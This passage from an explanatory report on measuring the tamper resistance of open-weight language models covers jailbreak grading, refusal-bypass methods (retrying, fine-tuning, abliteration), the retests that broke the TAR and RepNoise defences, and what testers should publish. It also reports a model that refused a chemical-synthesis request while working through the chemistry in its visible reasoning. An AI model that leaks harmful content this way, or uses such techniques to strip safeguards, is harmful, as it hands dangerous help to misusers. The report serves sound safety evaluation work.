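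As in the GLM-5.2 capability tests, the US models had their system-level protections switched off. The comparison shows that Kimi K3 is less capable than the best US models. It does not show that Kimi K3 gives attackers less help, because people who run it privately avoid the filters that ordinary customers of US models have to get past. Testers would need to compare the US models as the public gets them with an altered copy of Kimi K3 to measure the help available in practice. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights, so testers could now do this.

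Earlier in July, AISI had reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times. Retrying is a very weak attack, but it can defeat inconsistent refusals. A model that refuses half the time, independently on each attempt, will refuse five times in a row only about 3% of the time.

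### Whether the institutes have tested altered weights

Neither institute appears to have published a test of an altered version of a major developer's language model by late November 2026. AISI had said that it would test Kimi K3 once the weights were out, but its list of posts shows no follow-up, and the planned test would only have repeated its earlier capability tests. Its red-team posts up to November 23 also include no test of an altered open-weight language model. The institutes may have run such tests without publishing them.

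CAISI already had most of what it needed to compare GLM-5.2 before and after alteration. It had the weights on its own servers, a measured baseline, and private questions with marking guides. Running the same questions on an altered copy would have shown how much of the model's refusal behavior remained.

AISI researchers have published tests of altered weights, but on models trained for research. They took part in O'Brien and colleagues' study of language models trained without data on dangerous biology. In October 2026, twelve authors, including seven AISI researchers, did a similar study of protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Developers of some open-weight biological models leave viral data out of training as a protection, and AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that they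 have sometimes used this to justify releasing weights.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly changed their predictions for other proteins. The effect grew with model size. They then fine-tuned filtered models on the removed data and counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

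Fine-tuning restored the lost performance on both prediction tasks used to measure recovery. Larger models cost more to restore, but even the most expensive took only about $47 to $79 of computing time. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models had resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even a run of that length would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable training data. If so, the main obstacle is finding the data, as O'Brien and colleagues suspected, and a filter offers much less protection when the missing data are easy to get.

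These experiments concern missing knowledge, so they do not show how easily someone could remove the refusals of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Evidence on released language models comes mainly from outside government. Steph Guerra, who leads AI and biotechnology work at the research organisation RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team altered several open-weight models and found removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards a biological attack.

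## How answers are scored

A large tampering test produces too many answers for people to read. If TamperBench put all 313 StrongREJECT requests to the model in each of its 6,741 attempts, it collected about 2.1 million answers. Testers therefore leave most of the scoring to an automated grader, which is a rule or a model that decides whether each answer counts as harmful help. Graders make mistakes, and the same mistakes can distort a released model's score much more than an altered model's.

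### Refusal phrases and yes-or-no judgements

The simplest grader searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts every answer without one as compliance. This takes little computing and gives repeatable results, but it counts nonsense as compliance. When Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from Qwen3-4B before tampering, they found five refusals and five incoherent replies. A phrase search would probably have counted the incoherent replies as compliance, although the model had helped with none of the requests.

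Tampering can make this problem worse by damaging the model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested models after removing some of their weights. These models often wrote broken or off-topic text, which a phrase search counted as successful attacks. The search can also miss successful attacks, because some jailbreaks produce an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies.

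A second approach is to ask another language model for a yes-or-no verdict. A grader asked only whether the model refused will make many of the same mistakes as a phrase search, but one asked whether the answer contains the requested harmful content can reject nonsense. A yes-or-no verdict still gives a vague answer and a detailed plan the same score. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) also found that model graders working from written instructions tend to overrate answers that introduce a step-by-step guide but end without providing it.

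### The jailbreaks that produced little of use

By early 2024, many papers on jailbreaks were reporting success rates near 100%. Another reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and printed the start of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce this result. They found that most of the full answers were vacuous or incoherent, and the ones they printed contained no usable information about explosives. Several other well-known jailbreaks produced similar results.

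Researchers suspected that jailbreaks were making models less capable as well as more willing to answer. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, an open-weight model that its developers had trained not to refuse, so any change in the quality of its answers had to come from a change in ability. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most. Earlier grading methods did not detect this because they mainly checked whether the model refused.

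### StrongREJECT's scoring rule

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure both willingness and quality. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculates

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

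Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores 0. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1) / 2, or 0.75.

An average score reflects both how often a model refuses and how specific and convincing its answers are. In TamperBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about 10% of requests after malicious tampering, and its answers averaged 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Putting these averages into the formula gives about 0.85, which matches the average that Hossain and colleagues report. Refusals account for about two-thirds of the gap between this score and 1, and answers that were less than fully specific or convincing account for the rest.

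StrongREJECT does not check whether an answer is correct because its grader has no reference answer, so a fluent answer full of invented details can score well. The requests are also fairly easy. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the models' answers would not be dangerous. A high score therefore shows that a model gives detailed, plausible answers to harmful requests, but not that it has rare or dangerous expertise.

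### Agreement with human raters

To test the grader, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 answers from four models, including Dolphin, and used the median rating for each answer. The table compares several graders with these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each grader's ranking of the jailbreaks tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking.

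| Grader | Average overestimate | Average error, all answers | Average error, answers people rated above 0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| Model asked whether the answer is a refusal | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.25 | −0.29 |
| HarmBench, a model trained to give yes-or-no verdicts | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, written instructions | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
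| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

The phrase search tended to rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. HarmBench did almost as well as StrongREJECT despite giving only yes-or-no verdicts, so a scorer can produce a good average without a graded scale.

StrongREJECT's average error was 0.08, with an error of 0.04 on answers that people rated completely harmless and 0.20 on the rest, so about three-quarters of the answers must have been completely harmless. A successfully altered model produces mostly harmful answers, so the 0.20 error is a better guide than the average to how well the grader will do on it.

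TamperBench provides some evidence that scores depend on the grader. The two versions of StrongREJECT differed by less than 0.04 on average in the 2024 comparison. But on the tampered Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version with written instructions gave an average of 0.85 and the small trained model gave 0.76. Both scores support the conclusion that tampering worked, though a reader who compared a 0.85 from one study with a 0.76 from another could mistake a difference between graders for a difference between models.

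### Keywords and expert review

Neither version of StrongREJECT has a reference for what a correct answer should contain. A keyword grader has a rough one, because someone who knows the subject first lists the terms a good answer would include. CAISI used this method to measure detail. It can catch an answer that promises information but doesn't provide it, which a model grader would overrate. *HarmMetric Eval* found that the best measures comparing an answer's wording with a reference text outperformed graders working from written instructions. But keyword grading misses mistakes in how the terms fit together, such as a wrong quantity or steps in the wrong order, and it penalises correct answers that use different words or another method.

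Experts can catch these mistakes, but they are expensive and would need weeks to read thousands of answers. Testers therefore normally have them write marking guides and check a sample, as OpenAI did with a biosecurity expert for gpt-oss. Experts may also disagree about whether a vague step would stop a beginner, and they can't be sure that instructions would work just from reading them.

Researchers who report that a grader "agrees with humans" should say which humans. Souly and colleagues recruited theirs through a data-labelling company. That is reasonable for questions anyone can look up, but agreement with those recruits is little evidence that the grader would agree with a virologist about a virology answer.

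### When scales disagree

Hossain and colleagues also ran three other safety tests, whose rankings of the alterations by damage only partly matched StrongREJECT's. StrongREJECT's rank correlation was 0.71 with JailbreakBench, 0.66 with SafetyGap and 0.54 with Policy-Eval.

These correlations are moderate. If the increases follow a normal distribution, two tests with a correlation of 0.71 will agree about 76% of the time on which of two alterations did more damage. At 0.54 they will agree about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The tests are good enough to confirm that tampering generally raises harmfulness, but switching to another test could considerably change a ranking of models or defences.

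The graders are only part of the reason, because each test also uses its own requests. SafetyGap covers biological, chemical and cyber attacks, for example, while Policy-Eval judges answers against companies' usage policies. To isolate the effect of the graders, a tester has to run several of them on the same answers. *MultiBreak* (2026) did this with two recent graders, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, and found that the jailbreak success rates they produced differed by about 30% on each of two models.

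### An invented example of grader error

Suppose a grader catches 95% of harmful answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 80% of harmless ones (its specificity), wrongly flagging the other 20%. Suppose it also flags 22% of a released model's answers and 90% of the altered version's.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

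$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the baseline, this gives (0.22 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or about 3%. For the altered model, it gives 0.70 / 0.75, or about 93%.

| Per 1,000 answers | Truly harmful | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27 | 25 | 195 | 220 |
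| Altered model | 933 | 887 | 13 | 900 |

The correction matters most for the baseline because nearly all of its answers are harmless, and the grader wrongly flags some harmless answers as harmful. About nine in ten of the baseline's flagged answers are false alarms. Even a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to comply with 20% of requests. The altered model gives few harmless answers, so false alarms barely affect its score.

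The corrected figures show a well-protected model getting about 91 points worse, whereas the uncorrected figures would show a poorly protected model getting 68 points worse. The grader's errors therefore make the original protection look weaker and the effect of tampering look smaller than they are.

To use the formula, the tester must estimate the grader's error rates from a sample of answers labelled by people. The corrected baseline is very sensitive to this estimate. If people label 100 harmless answers and the grader passes 80 of them, its true specificity could plausibly be from about 72% to 88%. Over that range, the corrected baseline runs from 0% to 12%, while the altered model stays between 92% and 94%. A tester with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on labelling harmless answers when estimating a baseline. People can often read every flagged baseline answer too,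 which would mean only 66 answers in a test with 300 requests.

The correction can also go wrong if the tester estimates the error rates on one model and applies them to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared graders on exam questions answered by two models. In biology, one grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.18 for the first model and 1.53 for the second (guessing gives 1). Using one model's error rates to correct both scores can reverse which model appears better, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons.

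Fiedler did not test harmful answers, but tampering changes how a model writes, so the same problem could easily arise. If an altered model has an observed rate of 60%, the corrected rate is 53% using the error rates from the example. But if the altered model rambles and the grader wrongly flags half of its harmless answers, the corrected rate is 22%. It is safer to have people label separate samples from the baseline and the altered model.

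### How reliable model graders are

Several recent studies found fairly good agreement between model graders and people. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the researchers agreed with 91% of their grader's verdicts on whether an answer was unsafe, in a check of 80 selected answers that were probably harder than average. They agreed with only 79% of its verdicts on whether a model had refused a harmless request.

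*IndicSafeEval* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi for judgments of whether answers were safe. Agreement was lower on a finer scale, so more detailed scores can be less reliable.

The study closest to a tampering test, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), checked 300 answers from three fine-tuned models. People labelled 136 of the answers unsafe, and GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe. These totals are close, but they don't show how often the two agreed on the same answer. They disagreed on at least 14 answers, and possibly many more, since disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

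*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found graders to be much less reliable. The study collected human ratings of 6,642 answers to jailbreaks and other harmful requests, then tested four widely used graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Their average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a majority vote would not have solved the problem.

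However, people rated only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are usually the easiest to grade, and left mostly difficult cases. The low accuracy therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary test of a released model, where plain refusals may make up most of the answers. But it does show that a grader can be accurate overall and still do poorly on the answers that are hardest to judge.

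The same study also raises doubts about StrongREJECT. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful (about 22%), even though they counted partial compliance as harmful and ignored factual errors. But one of the attacks tried up to 10,000 variations of each request, which gave the grader many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, correcting for false alarms moved this attack from most successful to least successful.

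Tampering searches carry a similar risk. TamperBench searched for the highest StrongREJECT score, which could have favoured models whose answers fooled the grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test altered models, so the size of this effect is unknown. The moderate correlations with other tests suggest that the increases in TamperBench were not just grader error. A tester could check more directly by having people, or at least a different grader, score the chosen model's answers.

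The correction formula cannot give a reliable estimate when the grader is very inaccurate. If a grader is 57% accurate on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.14. The formula divides by that sum minus 1, or 0.14, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of about seven points in the corrected rate.

### Final answers and visible reasoning

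Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers have to decide whether to grade the reasoning too. A model can work through a harmful request in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. A grader that reads only the final answer will record a refusal, even though the user may have received the harmful content.

Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports several cases of this. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned and published the study, and another company, Superagent, carried it out. In one case, Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's open-weight model, refused a disguised request for a chemical synthesis but worked through the chemistry in technical detail in its reasoning, and it did so again when the testers repeated the attack. Claude Opus 4.8, the closed model used for comparison, once partly revealed harmful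 chemistry in its reasoning too.

The study recommends adding a protective layer around open-weight models and suggests building one as a next step, so the vendors may have a commercial interest in showing that the models need it. The testers also used Claude Opus 4.8 to help run and write the study, in which it performed best. Both facts are reasons for an outsider to repeat the work, though neither means the individual cases are wrong.

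The study's overall comparison is weaker evidence than its individual cases. On standard tests that graded only final answers, the three open-weight models scored between 79 and 94 out of 100, and Claude scored 95. When an AI agent invented new attacks and the testers also graded the models' reasoning, the open-weight models' scores fell by 36 to 44 points and Claude's fell by 5. Because the attacks and the graded text changed together, the drop does not show how much harmful content the reasoning added. Each model faced only about 12 attempts in each category, so a single success changed a category score by roughly 8 points. The testers acknowledge that another run would produce different attacks and counts.

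Grading the same answers twice, with and without the reasoning, would show how much the reasoning changes the score. For open-weight models, the score that includes reasoning is usually the better measure of misuse, because anyone who runs the model privately can read all the text it produces. The score for final answers alone is more relevant to a service that hides the reasoning from its users.

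Grading the reasoning as well as the answers can also change how much harm a tester attributes to tampering. If a released model refuses in its answers but gives the information in its reasoning, grading only the answers will make it seem that tampering exposed information users could already read. But a model may repeat a harmful request or mention a dangerous method while deciding to refuse, and a grader could mistake this for help. Testers who grade reasoning therefore need to measure the grader's false alarms on that text separately.

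## What must be published for a result to be checked

A tampering result depends on many choices, from which file the tester downloaded to which text the grader read. Other people can check the result only if the tester publishes enough detail about those choices. The amount of detail they need depends on the kind of check they want to make.

### Three kinds of check

The easiest check is to recompute the scores from saved answers. A second person reruns the grader on the same answers and averages the scores. This can catch arithmetic errors, and trying a different grader can show how much the score depends on the first one. But rescoring can't reveal errors made before the model wrote its answers, such as a tester altering the wrong file.

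Rerunning the test is a more demanding check. A second person downloads the same weights, alters them in the same way and asks the model the same questions. If the new scores are very different, the first result may have depended on luck or on a step that the tester forgot to report.

Another team can also test the same claim with its own attacks, questions and grader, which is the best way to expose a flaw in the original design. For example, a defence might survive one kind of fine-tuning in every rerun but fail immediately against another. The original measurements would be correct, but the claim that the defence resists fine-tuning would be wrong. Hossain and colleagues did this kind of check when they attacked five hardened models with their own methods.

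Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" for these checks but don't agree on what each one means, so it is safer to describe what the second team did.

### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a tester should report and which checks depend on it.

| Item | What to report | Checks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and file hash | Rerun, new test |
| Precision | Bits used to store each weight, before and after alteration | Rerun, new test |
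| Hardware and software | Type of processor, hours of use, software versions | Rerun |
| Kind of alteration | Fine-tuning, merging, abliteration or another kind | Rerun, new test |
| Search budget | Number of attempts, amount of training, cost, and the rule for choosing which attempt to report | Rerun, new test |
| Questions | Full text, or at least their number, source and subjects | All three |
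| Answers | Every answer from the baseline and the altered model | Recomputing |
| Grader | Version, instructions and measured error rates | Recomputing, rerun |
| Baseline scores | The released model's results on the same questions | All three |
| Uncertainty | Number of repeated runs, the spread between them, and the margin of error from the number of questions | Rerun, new test |

A file hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the code, so two testers whose hashes match know that they have the same model. A model's name is less reliable because a developer can replace the files without changing the name.

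Hardware usually matters less, although small rounding differences between processors can change some answers. Reporting it mainly shows how much computing a rerun would need. O'Brien and colleagues report that their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 processors, which is within reach of many university laboratories.

Both the headline claim and the technical details should specify the kind of alteration tested. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning, although people who run a model privately can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with far fewer resources.

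### Two defences that failed on a second look

Small, easily omitted details can reverse a conclusion. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested two defences whose developers had reported good results. One was a version of TAR, the training method described earlier, meant to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. The other was RepNoise, which is meant to scramble a model's internal signals for harmful questions so that fine-tuning cannot restore the answers.

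The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the preprint that introduced TAR, described it as the first method to hold up under the attacks considered in the paper.

Qi and colleagues, who worked at Princeton and Google, first repeated the original tests with one change. They used the models that the inventors had released, with the inventors' own software and settings. That software presented the training examples in the same order every time, so an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times.

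TAR's inventors had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely, with the model still scoring about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, the score expected from guessing. The third attack had raised the score to about 45%. In the new runs, the best score for each of the three attacks was above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. RepNoise failed in a similar way. At two of its three training settings, the most harmful of the five altered models was about as harmful as an altered copy of the undefended model.

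The inventors had reported their figures accurately. Their scores fell within the range of the five new runs, and when Qi and colleagues turned the shuffling off again, they reproduced the RepNoise results. A second tester who only reran the published software would therefore have confirmed the numbers and might have concluded that the defence worked.

A single failed run is weak evidence that a protection holds because, like a short search over settings, it can miss an attack that works. If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, a single run will fail 70% of the time, but five independent runs will all fail only 17% of the time. Repeating a run with the training examples in the same order adds no information, because it produces the same result. An attacker can shuffle the examples and keep the best model, so the highest result from several runs is the relevant figure for a claim about worst-case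 security.

The ordinary margin of error would not have revealed the problem either. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so a score of 60% has a 95% margin of about 3 percentage points. That margin accounts only for which questions happened to be in the test. Differences between runs of the attack were more than ten times as large here, so a report needs to include both the margin of error and the variation between runs.

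### Software, question format and averages

Qi and colleagues then replaced the inventors' training software with a widely used program from Hugging Face, keeping the same settings, and the attacks generally became more consistent and more successful. They also changed the training schedule slightly, which made one unreliable attack on TAR succeed every time. They found this change by studying why the original attacks sometimes failed. A tester who only works through a standard list of attacks could easily miss it.

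The format of the questions also affected the score. In the original test, the first public version of TAR's biology model scored about 25%, so it appeared to have lost the knowledge. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the conversational format that Llama 3 normally uses, and had either people or GPT-4o identify the model's choice from its written answer. The score rose above 45% with the same weights, which showed that the model still had much of the knowledge and that the original format had hidden it.

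TAR's inventors later released a second version without this weakness, but it responded to harmless biology questions as if they were dangerous. Qi and colleagues used the second version for most of their tests, at the inventors' request. If a report doesn't specify the version of TAR, readers can't tell which of these results apply.

Further experiments cast doubt on the claim that either method removes knowledge. Fine-tuning a model protected with RepNoise on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. A model protected with TAR recovered much of its score on the weapons-related questions after fine-tuning on biology text covering knowledge that TAR was meant to preserve. If the harmful knowledge had been removed, training on text that did not contain it should not have restored it. To check results like these, readers need to know what was in the training data as well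 as how much there was.

An average can also hide a successful attack. The TAR paper tested its defence against 28 attacks and gave the mean result in its main table. Of the 28, 20 were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same dataset. Only two trained a small set of added weights, a method that takes less compute, and these largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks had left the model's score at 25% and two had raised it to 60%, the average would have been 27.5%. The paper disclosed the two failures but did not emphasise them in its claims about security.

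This retest covers only two defences, and Qi and colleagues say that such methods may still make attacks harder. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the inventors claimed to resist, which makes the failures stronger evidence against those claims. They recommend that inventors state precisely which attacks a defence is meant to resist, as manufacturers do for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover longer attacks.

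Qi and colleagues could run these tests because the inventors had published their models and software. They also wrote to both teams to confirm they were using the methods correctly. A defence whose inventors publish neither may keep a better reputation just because nobody can test it.

### Claims in different units

The retest fits the pattern that Casper and colleagues found. Inventors often claim that their defences resist thousands of examples or more, but defences have withstood at most several hundred steps in other people's tests. Those that do last for a while usually make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

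Numbers of training examples and training steps are hard to compare because each step normally uses a batch of examples, and batch sizes vary. Going through 10,000 examples once takes 2,500 steps in batches of 4, but only about 78 in batches of 128. A defence could therefore resist training on 10,000 examples, as its inventors claim, and still fail after 300 steps in someone else's test.

Hossain and colleagues miss this distinction when they cite the same review. They give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look like a factor of ten or more. The pattern of overstatement is probably real, but the best evidence for it comes from direct retests of the same defence, as with RepNoise and TAR. Comparing the two figures doesn't establish how large the overstatement is.

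O'Brien and colleagues tried to compare the efforts made in different papers. They looked for studies that had used fine-tuning to draw dangerous biology knowledge out of open-weight language models with at least 1 billion parameters. They found ten, by teams led by Fan, Hu, Sheshadri, Che, Łucki, Qian, Deeb, Muhamed, Tamirisa and Qi, and compared them with their own. The last column of the table is the product of their figures for batch size and steps.

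| Team | Most unique examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Batch × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Sheshadri | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Fan | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Che | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Qian | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Muhamed | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
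| Qi | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The ranking of the attacks depends on whether one counts steps or examples. Łucki's team ran six times as many steps as Tamirisa's, but Tamirisa's may have processed about 21 times as many examples. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack had ten times as many steps as Qi's, but only 2.5 times as many examples. These example counts are upper limits, because they multiply a paper's largest batch size by the number of steps in its longest run, and the two may come from different experiments. They also don't account for the length of each example or how well the tester chose it.

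More training doesn't always make a better test. O'Brien and colleagues point out that some teams, including Qi's, trained for much longer than they needed to break the defence. The table records all the effort a team spent, including any after the defence had failed.

Published accounts differ on how long TAR was tested and how long it held. Qi and colleagues say that its inventors claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, and they list original attacks that ran for 1,000. The effort table gives 500 as the most that the inventors tested. In the abstract of the conference version, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) say that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". These figures may come from different versions of the paper or different experiments, and a reader would need to know which to work out how long the defence held.

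O'Brien and colleagues could not include OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, by Wallace and colleagues, in the table because it describes extensive fine-tuning but does not report the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps. Another team therefore can't tell whether its own attack was weaker or stronger than OpenAI's. OpenAI might have had good reasons to withhold its training data, but publishing these three numbers alone would have given an attacker very little help.

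O'Brien and colleagues' results should also be read with some care, because they tested models they had built themselves, and their graphs show the mean and spread of four fine-tuning runs instead of the run that weakened the protections most. But they released their models and code, so others can look for a run that weakens the protections further.

Casper and colleagues list text processed, steps, computing power and effort as competing measures, and say that existing testing tools do not settle which to use. No single unit would solve the problem, but a tester can avoid most of the confusion by reporting all four measures and the batch size.

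### Gaps in public reports

The same omissions affect assessments of AI companies in general. Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. They say this information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or establishes whether the results apply more widely. Readers usually can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. The contracts that govern private access are rarely public.

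Developers of open-weight models often don't publish their own measurements. Dombrowski and colleagues note, for example, that Meta generally gave no numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. An outsider can still measure the baseline but has no developer's figure to check it against.

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that sets out the scope, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and how much confidence readers should have. Goyal and colleagues point to a similar proposal for "audit cards", which would also record what access the auditor had. A common form would make omissions easier to notice, because an unreported search budget, for example, would leave a blank field.

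Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the conditions behind them change, because companies constantly update their services. An open-weight file with a known hash doesn't change, so a measured compliance rate for it stays valid. But a finding that nobody could remove the protection can become outdated as attackers invent new methods, so it needs a date and a list of the methods tried.

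### Material that is dangerous to publish

Some items on the checklist can help people cause harm. A full set of questions about weapons may show a beginner what to ask, and detailed answers may contain dangerous information. Altered weights let other testers check almost everything, but they are also a working model without protections. Complete instructions for altering the weights let anyone with enough computing power make such a model.

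Test questions become less useful once they are public, because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. CAISI kept its 30 malicious cyber requests private, which protects the test for future models but prevents outsiders from rerunning it, looking for badly written questions or finding mistakes in the marking guides.

Withholding material makes readers depend more on the tester's skill and honesty. Several partial solutions exist, and they differ in what readers must still take on trust.

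| Solution | What others can check | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless stand-in questions | Everything, including by rerunning the test | That the scores reflect dangerous ability |
| Redacted answers | The totals and some of the grader's decisions | The grading of the missing passages |
| Access for vetted researchers | Whatever those researchers may see | The choice of researchers and the limits on what they can report |
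| Private confirmation by a second tester | That two testers agree | That the second tester was independent and thorough |

#### Harmless stand-ins

WMDP is the best-known example of the first solution. Its questions are harmless in themselves, so its creators could publish them. This let O'Brien and colleagues measure how many answers models can guess from the options alone. Random guessing would score 25%, but three language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported training cutoff about three months before WMDP came out, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

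All three models got 405 of the 1,273 questions right in this way, or about 32%. When O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions, the accuracy of their unfiltered model fell from 53% to 43%, and its lead over their most heavily filtered model shrank from about 13 percentage points to 9. The filtering still seemed to work, but the full test had made its effect look larger than it was. Outsiders could not have discovered this if the questions had been secret.

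Even if harmless questions about viruses are a good stand-in for dangerous ones, a model's answers to them can't establish whether it can also give dangerous help. A tester could run a small private test alongside a large public one. Others could check the method on the public questions, and the tester could use the private ones to see whether the results carry over to more dangerous material.

#### Redacted answers

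A tester can remove dangerous details from the model's answers and publish the rest, along with each grader's score. Readers can then recompute the averages and see whether the model refused. But they may not be able to tell whether a confident answer is useful, because that depends on the details the tester removed.

The tester can publish a hash of the file containing the full answers, so that researchers who later get access to the file can confirm that nobody has changed it since. The hash would not show whether the tester had left answers out of the file at the start.

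#### Vetted researchers

Some material is too sensitive for general release but reasonably safe to share with known researchers. For instance, people must register before they can download WMDP's collection of biology papers, which is used to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Registration keeps out casual visitors, but how well it keeps out determined ones depends on how carefully someone checks the applications.

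A neutral body would be a better custodian of withheld answers than the tester of an open-weight model, because it would have less reason to turn away critics. A tester that controls access could restrict anyone who wants to see the answers, much as OpenAI restricted the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

#### A second tester

A tester can also ask another organisation to confirm the result privately. Open weights make this easier because both can start from the same public file and need to share only the questions and how the model was altered. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and a shortened version to the public.

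A result may be called "confirmed" whether a second tester reran the whole test, only recomputed an average, or only read a draft. A useful confirmation would include a description of what was checked, the second tester's own scores, and who paid for the check. If both testers used the same questions and grader, they may have made the same mistakes.

What to publish should depend on how much the material adds to what people can already get. For a small model with thousands of altered copies online, there is little reason to hide the size of the search or the refusal rates. There is more reason to withhold detailed answers about pathogens from a much more capable model. In either case, the tester can usually publish the model's hash, the search budget, the baseline and the uncertainty without giving attackers much help.

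### Whether to give prior notice

A tester who finds that a protection can be removed must also decide whether to tell the developer or host before publishing. Software security researchers often report a flaw privately and wait for the company to fix it, so that criminals do not learn of it first. Much of this reasoning fails for open weights, because attackers can keep using copies they have already downloaded.

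Waiting also has drawbacks, because it leaves companies that rely on the model unaware of the weakness and gives the developer time to prepare a public response or pressure the tester. If the tester agrees to wait until the developer is satisfied, the developer can effectively block publication. And when thousands of abliterated models are already available, attackers learn almost nothing new from another report that a model's refusals can be removed.

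The best argument for notifying the developer is that the developer may catch the tester's mistakes, such as using an outdated file, leaving out a recommended prompt or downloading a copy that someone else had altered. Qi and colleagues' contact with TAR's inventors helped in a similar way. If Qi and colleagues had tested only the first version, readers might have assumed that the newer one had the same problem with question formats.

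Advance notice also lets the developer comment, so that readers see both accounts at once. Hosts can sometimes respond too, by adding a filter if they run the model as a service or by taking down altered copies if they distribute models. Takedowns have limited effect because, as Casper and colleagues note, sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify models that break their rules. Neither measure secures copies on private computers.

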